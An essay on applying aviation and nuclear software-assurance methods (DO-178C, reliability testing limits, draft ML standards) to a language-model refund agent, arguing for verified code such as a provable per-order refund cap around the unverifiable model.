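By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once per billion hours takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand test rigs running continuously would need 340 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) uses a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 copies running together would take an average of 114 years to produce one.

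*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches a similar result by a different argument. Someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and then sees it run for *t*₀ hours without failing, should put the chance that it survives another *t* hours at *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failure therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and it would need a billion such hours to have an even chance of lasting a billion more.

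They also point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that anyone judging by behaviour alone has to run the repaired program for a long time to rule this out. Much of the evidence gathered before a change therefore no longer applies after it. This matters more for an agent than for an aircraft, because the agent's model may be in use for only a few months.

The shop needs only much weaker claims. Its 600 clean conversations for R4, the returns policy, only have to support a limit of one failure in 200. Supporting a limit of one in a million would take 3 million clean conversations. Running them at 3 cents each would cost $90,000, but one person writing 50 a day would need about 240 years to write them all. Somewhere between failure rates of one in 1,000 and one in 10,000, testing stops being a practical way to support a claim about the model.

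### What aviation accepts in place of test hours

Nobody can run 3 billion hours of tests, so developers working under DO-178C show instead that they followed a planned process, that reviewers could read the design and the code, and that the tests exercised the whole program. Rushby, in *Scientific Certification*, describes this as showing "how hard we've tried" because developers cannot demonstrate how well they have done.

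This leaves a puzzle. Regulators state the tolerable risk as a failure rate, but DO-178C's objectives are about correctness, and a higher level mostly means more of them. Rushby's 2011 paper connects the two through the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure however long it runs:

P(failure) ≤ P(imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect).

Nuclear engineers assume that the software in a reactor's protection system is imperfect, and run enough random tests to show that its probability of failing on a demand is below about one in 1,000. For the British plant Sizewell B, the target was one failure in 1,000 demands on the primary protection system, according to *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*. Aviation engineers instead assume that imperfect software will fail, so their whole case depends on making imperfection unlikely.

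Rushby doubts that the process achieves as much as the billion-hour figure implies. From several incidents, he estimates that recent aircraft software fails perhaps once in 10 million hours, or more often. He also thinks that extensive testing of whole aircraft deserves some of the credit. By his rough figures, level A may leave a one in 10,000 chance that a program is imperfect.

For a language model, the first factor, the probability that the software is imperfect, is 1. The refund agent's model sometimes fails, so evidence about process cannot support a claim that it is perfect. Like nuclear engineers, the shop has to rely on the second factor, the probability that imperfect software fails when used, and testing will support a claim of about one failure in 1,000, roughly the same limit that nuclear engineers reach.

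The table shows which of DO-178C's kinds of evidence the shop can still collect.

| Evidence | Refund tool's code | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Plans, baselines and change records | Yes | For the shop's use of the model, but not for its training or servers |
| Reviewed requirements | Yes | Yes, with a permitted failure rate |
| Readable design and code | Yes | No |
| Trace from requirement to implementation | Yes | Only as far as the model's input |
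| Tests written from requirements | A pass counts until the next change | A pass is one sample |
| Code coverage | Yes | No |
| Independent checking | Yes | Yes, of the tests and their results |

A good record with earlier releases adds a little confidence in the next one. If a method has succeeded in all of *n* earlier projects, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, Littlewood and Strigini put the expected chance of success in the next project at (*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2). After 20 releases without a serious fault, a team should be about 95% confident that the 21st will have none either. This holds only if the next release resembles the earlier ones, so 20 successful prompt edits are weak evidence that switching to a new model will succeed.

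### How code coverage loses its meaning

Code coverage measures how much of a program the tests exercise. Level A requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means the tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

Suppose the refund tool's code pays if the return is in time or staff have recorded a fault, provided that the total refunded on the order stays within $200. The three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough:

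| Test | In time | Fault recorded | Within $200 | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Yes | Pay | Starting point |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | Refuse | Lateness changes the result of test 1 |
| 3 | No | Yes | Yes | Pay | A fault changes the result of test 2 |
| 4 | Yes | No | No | Refuse | The limit changes the result of test 1 |

Tests 1 and 4 alone would take the decision both ways, which is enough for level B, without ever trying a faulty product.

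Rushby explains that MC/DC makes testing thorough and also checks how detailed the requirements are. Engineers write the tests from the requirements but measure coverage on the code, so they can reach full coverage only if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. The measurement also exposes extraneous code, such as a leftover condition that pays any refund to a staff account, because none of the four tests would exercise it properly.

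A neural network has no such decisions to cover. It performs much the same multiplications and additions on every input. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every neuron takes part to some degree each time, so a single test case can give 100% coverage. The message "hello" could give full coverage without testing anything about refunds. The network has no branch for faulty kettles, so a coverage report cannot show that nobody tested that case. It also cannot reveal unintended behaviour, such as when an aircraft detector identified a traffic cone as a helicopter.

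The shop can measure its coverage of situations instead. If it distinguishes 12 kinds of request, four ranges of order age, three tool states (working, returning an error and returning nothing) and customers with and without stored notes, it has 288 combinations. It can count the test conversations for each combination and write some where there are none. This finds gaps in the test set, but it does not show how the model handles requests outside the 12 kinds, which customers will also send.

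### New rules for machine learning in aviation

Aviation's draft standard for machine learning is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation to the FAA, the first issue excludes models that adapt in use and covers only supervised learning, which means training on examples paired with the right answers. It goes no higher than level C, so a developer cannot use it for a component that the safety analysis assigns to level A or B.

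SAE's first ballot on the draft ended in April 2025 and drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then aimed to publish in June 2026. Its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, later gave a target of 31 December 2026 and still listed the document as a draft. An analysis of what reinforcement learning would require is due in June 2027.

A general language-model agent is outside the draft's scope. Developers train such a model to predict the next piece of text in a large collection of documents, then usually adjust it by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for higher-scoring answers. An agent with a memory also adapts in use. A deployer can borrow ideas from the draft but cannot claim to comply with it.

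The FAA and EASA are both cautious, but they work differently. EASA writes general guidance first and will initially accept no learned components at levels A or B. The FAA learns from individual projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one by Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, in which a small neural network recommends a cruising altitude and the pilot decides whether to follow it. The FAA and Collins agreed on the evidence required for the network at level D.

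The FAA also objects that the draft standard concentrates on how developers build a model and not on what the finished model does. The agency wants applicants to set and meet requirements for the finished model, including its expected error, the statistical confidence in its output, its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. This approach suits a deployer much better than a standard about training. To measure sensitivity, for example, the shop can reword 100 test requests and count how many decisions change.

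EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025, and describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, written in response to the EU's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, they cover supervised and unsupervised learning and leave generative AI, including language models, for later. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released further draft guidance that adds reinforcement learning and more autonomous systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report for the FAA from the same month, concludes that aviation needs new standards and certification processes made for AI.

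A looser framework would not let a language model through either. Luettig, Akhiat and Daw, in *ML meets aerospace*, describe the Overarching Properties, which a working group developed with NASA and the FAA. Instead of meeting dozens of objectives, an applicant argues that a system has three properties:

- **Intent:** the specified behaviour is what people actually want.
- **Correctness:** the system behaves as specified in foreseeable conditions.
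- **Innocuity:** anything in the system that the specification does not require has no unacceptable effect.

Innocuity is the hard property to establish for the refund agent. Its model can also write poems, legal advice and computer code, and refunds require almost none of that. The shop cannot remove these abilities or show that they are harmless, so it can only limit what the agent can do with them.

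The British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators reached a similar position in their joint principles for AI in nuclear applications, published in September 2024. They advise developers to consider both how serious an AI failure would be and how much the AI does without human involvement. By that test, the refund agent needs more care than an agent that drafts the same replies for staff to send, even if both use the same model.

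### Whether DO-178C makes software safer

Aviation's methods are most worth borrowing if they work, and there is less evidence for that than the industry's reputation suggests. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, found no public data on the effect of that standard, the predecessor of DO-178C, after 22 years of use. More than 22,000 certified jets were in service, and nobody had attributed the loss of one on a passenger flight to software failure. Daniels called this result comforting and surprising.

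The record depends on what counts as a software failure. In most of the incidents Daniels considered, the software met its requirements, but the requirements were unsafe in circumstances nobody had foreseen. His example is a Lufthansa A320 that ran off the end of a wet runway at Warsaw in 1993. The software held back part of the braking until sensors registered weight on both main landing legs, and the aircraft had touched down on one. The 737 MAX crashes happened after Daniels wrote, but they fit the pattern, because MCAS moved the stabiliser as Boeing had designed it to. The record is therefore fairly good evidence that aviation's methods produce programs that meet their requirements, but much weaker evidence that the requirements are safe.

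It is also unclear how much the standard contributes to safety. Graydon and Holloway note in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that careful developers may both follow the standard and build safe software, in which case the standard need not be what makes the software safe. Several participants at a workshop they organised thought the best teams would still build acceptably safe systems without it. Rushby lists other possible causes: thorough accident investigations, long experience, a culture of safety, and aircraft designs that change slowly. Few organisations that run AI agents have any of these.

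There is also no good evidence that higher levels produce better code. Daniels cites a study that ran automated checks on the source code of military transport aircraft and found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between levels A and B. This is a limited test of the levels, because level A adds few objectives to level B and an anomaly in the code is not necessarily a dangerous fault. Daniels proposed an experiment in which one team would verify an existing open-source program to level D, while another verified it to level C, then B, then A. Comparing the defects found with the effort spent would show what each level adds.

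In *Explicate ’78*, Holloway and Graydon (2018) wrote out, level by level, the argument that DO-178C leaves implicit. They observe that this argument relies fundamentally on a separate safety process and on the system requirements that DO-178C takes as its starting point. A deployer that copied only the tests and records would leave out both. The refund agent's original limit, which applied to each payment, was an error in the requirements. A program that implemented it perfectly, with full MC/DC coverage, would still have let a customer collect $400 on one order.

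Baselines, traceability and change records are worth borrowing regardless of aviation's safety record, and even if nobody ever measures their effect on accidents. A test result is evidence about the version tested, and is worth little if nobody knows whether that version is running. Rushby defends process on this ground, even while criticising standards for showing effort instead of results. The argument for five assurance levels, or for 30 independent checks at the highest level, is much weaker. Daniels would warn anyone who borrows selectively that it is easy to drop a part that matters when nobody knows which parts of a standard work.

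### When approval delays a safety fix

A more practical objection is that careful approval keeps dangerous software in use while a better version is under review. In aviation, accidents in which disoriented pilots flew a sound aircraft into the ground once caused half of all deaths. Enhanced warning systems, which require complex software, have largely eliminated these accidents, and each additional year spent approving the systems would have led to more deaths.

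Standards take even longer than approvals. DO-178C took more than six years to write, and the committee writing ED-324 has been working for seven. The research behind the FAA's June 2026 report ended in September 2024, 21 months before the report appeared. Google announced a replacement for Gemini 4 Argon when the model was seven weeks old. A committee cannot write rules for a particular model in that time.

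The usual reply is that the effort spent on assurance should be proportionate to the potential harm. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) applies this to AI tools that aviation companies use in their own work. A tool may need no qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output, but if people rely on the output unchecked, the tool needs as much assurance as the risk warrants.

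Whether the refund agent's 12-day trial is worth running depends on how much a faulty version could pay out. Suppose a new version would halve the failure rate, from 5% of conversations to 2.5%. Holding it back from 95% of customers for 12 days means about 95 additional failures. Most are harmless, and at ten minutes of staff time each, they cost about $475 in wages at $30 an hour. Suppose also that the new version has a 2% chance of a fault that would make it pay out as much as the daily cap allows. The shop would lose $60,000 in a day if it had released that version to everyone, but about $3,400 in the trial. The trial therefore saves about $1,100 on average, more than twice what the delay costs. If the agent could refund only $20 per conversation, the saving would fall to about $130, and the shop should skip the trial.

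The 2% is a guess, and the answer depends on it. But the calculation takes five minutes and is a better basis for deciding than a rule that every release needs a trial or a general feeling that trials are slow. Approving changes in advance can also save time, though few device makers do it.

The objection is strongest when the same slow process applies to everything. The refund limit and the code that enforces it may stay the same for years, while the model behind the agent changes every few months. The shop can check the code very thoroughly because it does not have to repeat the work each time the model changes.

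### Ordinary code around the model

Engineers who want to use a component they cannot verify usually put a simpler one around it. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) cites a review of 329 publications on AI safety. Two of the five main approaches in that review are restricting a model to a predefined set of safe outputs and providing a fallback for when the model fails. The critical requirement then applies to the simpler component, which engineers can verify in the ordinary way.

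The refund limit is a good candidate. Let *S*ₙ be the total refunded on an order after *n* requests, and let *a* be the amount of the next request. The refund tool pays only if *a* > 0 and *S*ₙ + *a* ≤ 200. A payment brings the total to *S*ₙ + *a*, which is at most $200, and a refusal leaves it unchanged. The total starts at zero, so it can never exceed $200, whatever requests arrive and in whatever sequence. The argument does not depend on the model, so it holds for a new snapshot, a faulty prompt, or a customer who has taken control of the conversation.

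The argument does depend on some facts about the rest of the system:

- The tool checks the total and records the payment in one indivisible step. Otherwise two simultaneous requests could both read the old total and both pay.
- The agent has no other way to send money, such as a tool for issuing gift cards.
- The order system records every refund, including those that staff pay by hand.

Littlewood and Strigini warn that a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, which may differ from reality. Here, the description could be wrong about the three facts above, so the shop should test them and retest them after any change to the payment system.

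The benefit can be large because the probabilities multiply. Rushby reports that the chance that a simple monitor is imperfect is independent, in the relevant sense, of the main system's reliability. Suppose the model requests too large a refund in one conversation out of 200, and the shop judges the chance of any flaw in the limit's code to be one in 1,000. The chance that a given conversation breaks the limit is then at most one in 200,000. To show this by testing the whole agent, the shop would need about 600,000 clean conversations, which is five years of traffic. The one in 1,000 is still a judgement, and if the code is flawed, the limit may fail every time. But a reviewer can form a reasonable opinion of a few lines of code by reading them, which nobody can do for the model's weights.

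The limit does not prevent some harms. The agent can refund $150 for a kettle that the customer broke, or refuse to pay an honest customer, without exceeding it.

A filter can block a list of words, but an answer can be rude or insulting without any of them, and no program can define contempt precisely enough to prove that an answer contains none.

Code can prevent some false answers by filling in the refund amount and delivery date from the order system, so that the model never writes them. It cannot check all of the model's other statements, such as an assurance that a blender is safe to use with boiling soup.

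**Unfair answers.** Unfairness may not be visible in any one conversation. Suppose the agent accepts 70% of late claims from customers who write fluently and 55% of equally good late claims from customers who do not. Each decision looks defensible, and the code that enforces the limit detects no error. The shop can find the difference only by comparing the two groups, and it needs about 160 conversations from each for an 80% chance of detecting it.

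For these harms, the shop can only run tests that support a claimed failure rate of about one in 1,000, regularly read real conversations, and give customers an easy way to reach a person. The shop should not give the agent a task if one failure in 1,000 would be intolerable and no code can prevent the failure.

Verifying the surrounding code used to be too expensive for most organisations. The proof for seL4, a small operating system kernel, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after first fixing bugs it had found. Although Claude is stochastic, an ordinary program checks each proof and rejects any with a wrong step, so a bad attempt wastes computing time but does not produce a false guarantee.

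One of the proofs shows that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a certain size. That is useful, but it doesn't show that the shop's code enforces the refund limit. Someone at the shop still has to write down what that code must guarantee. If they write $2,000 instead of $200, or "per payment" instead of "per order", the proof will still succeed.
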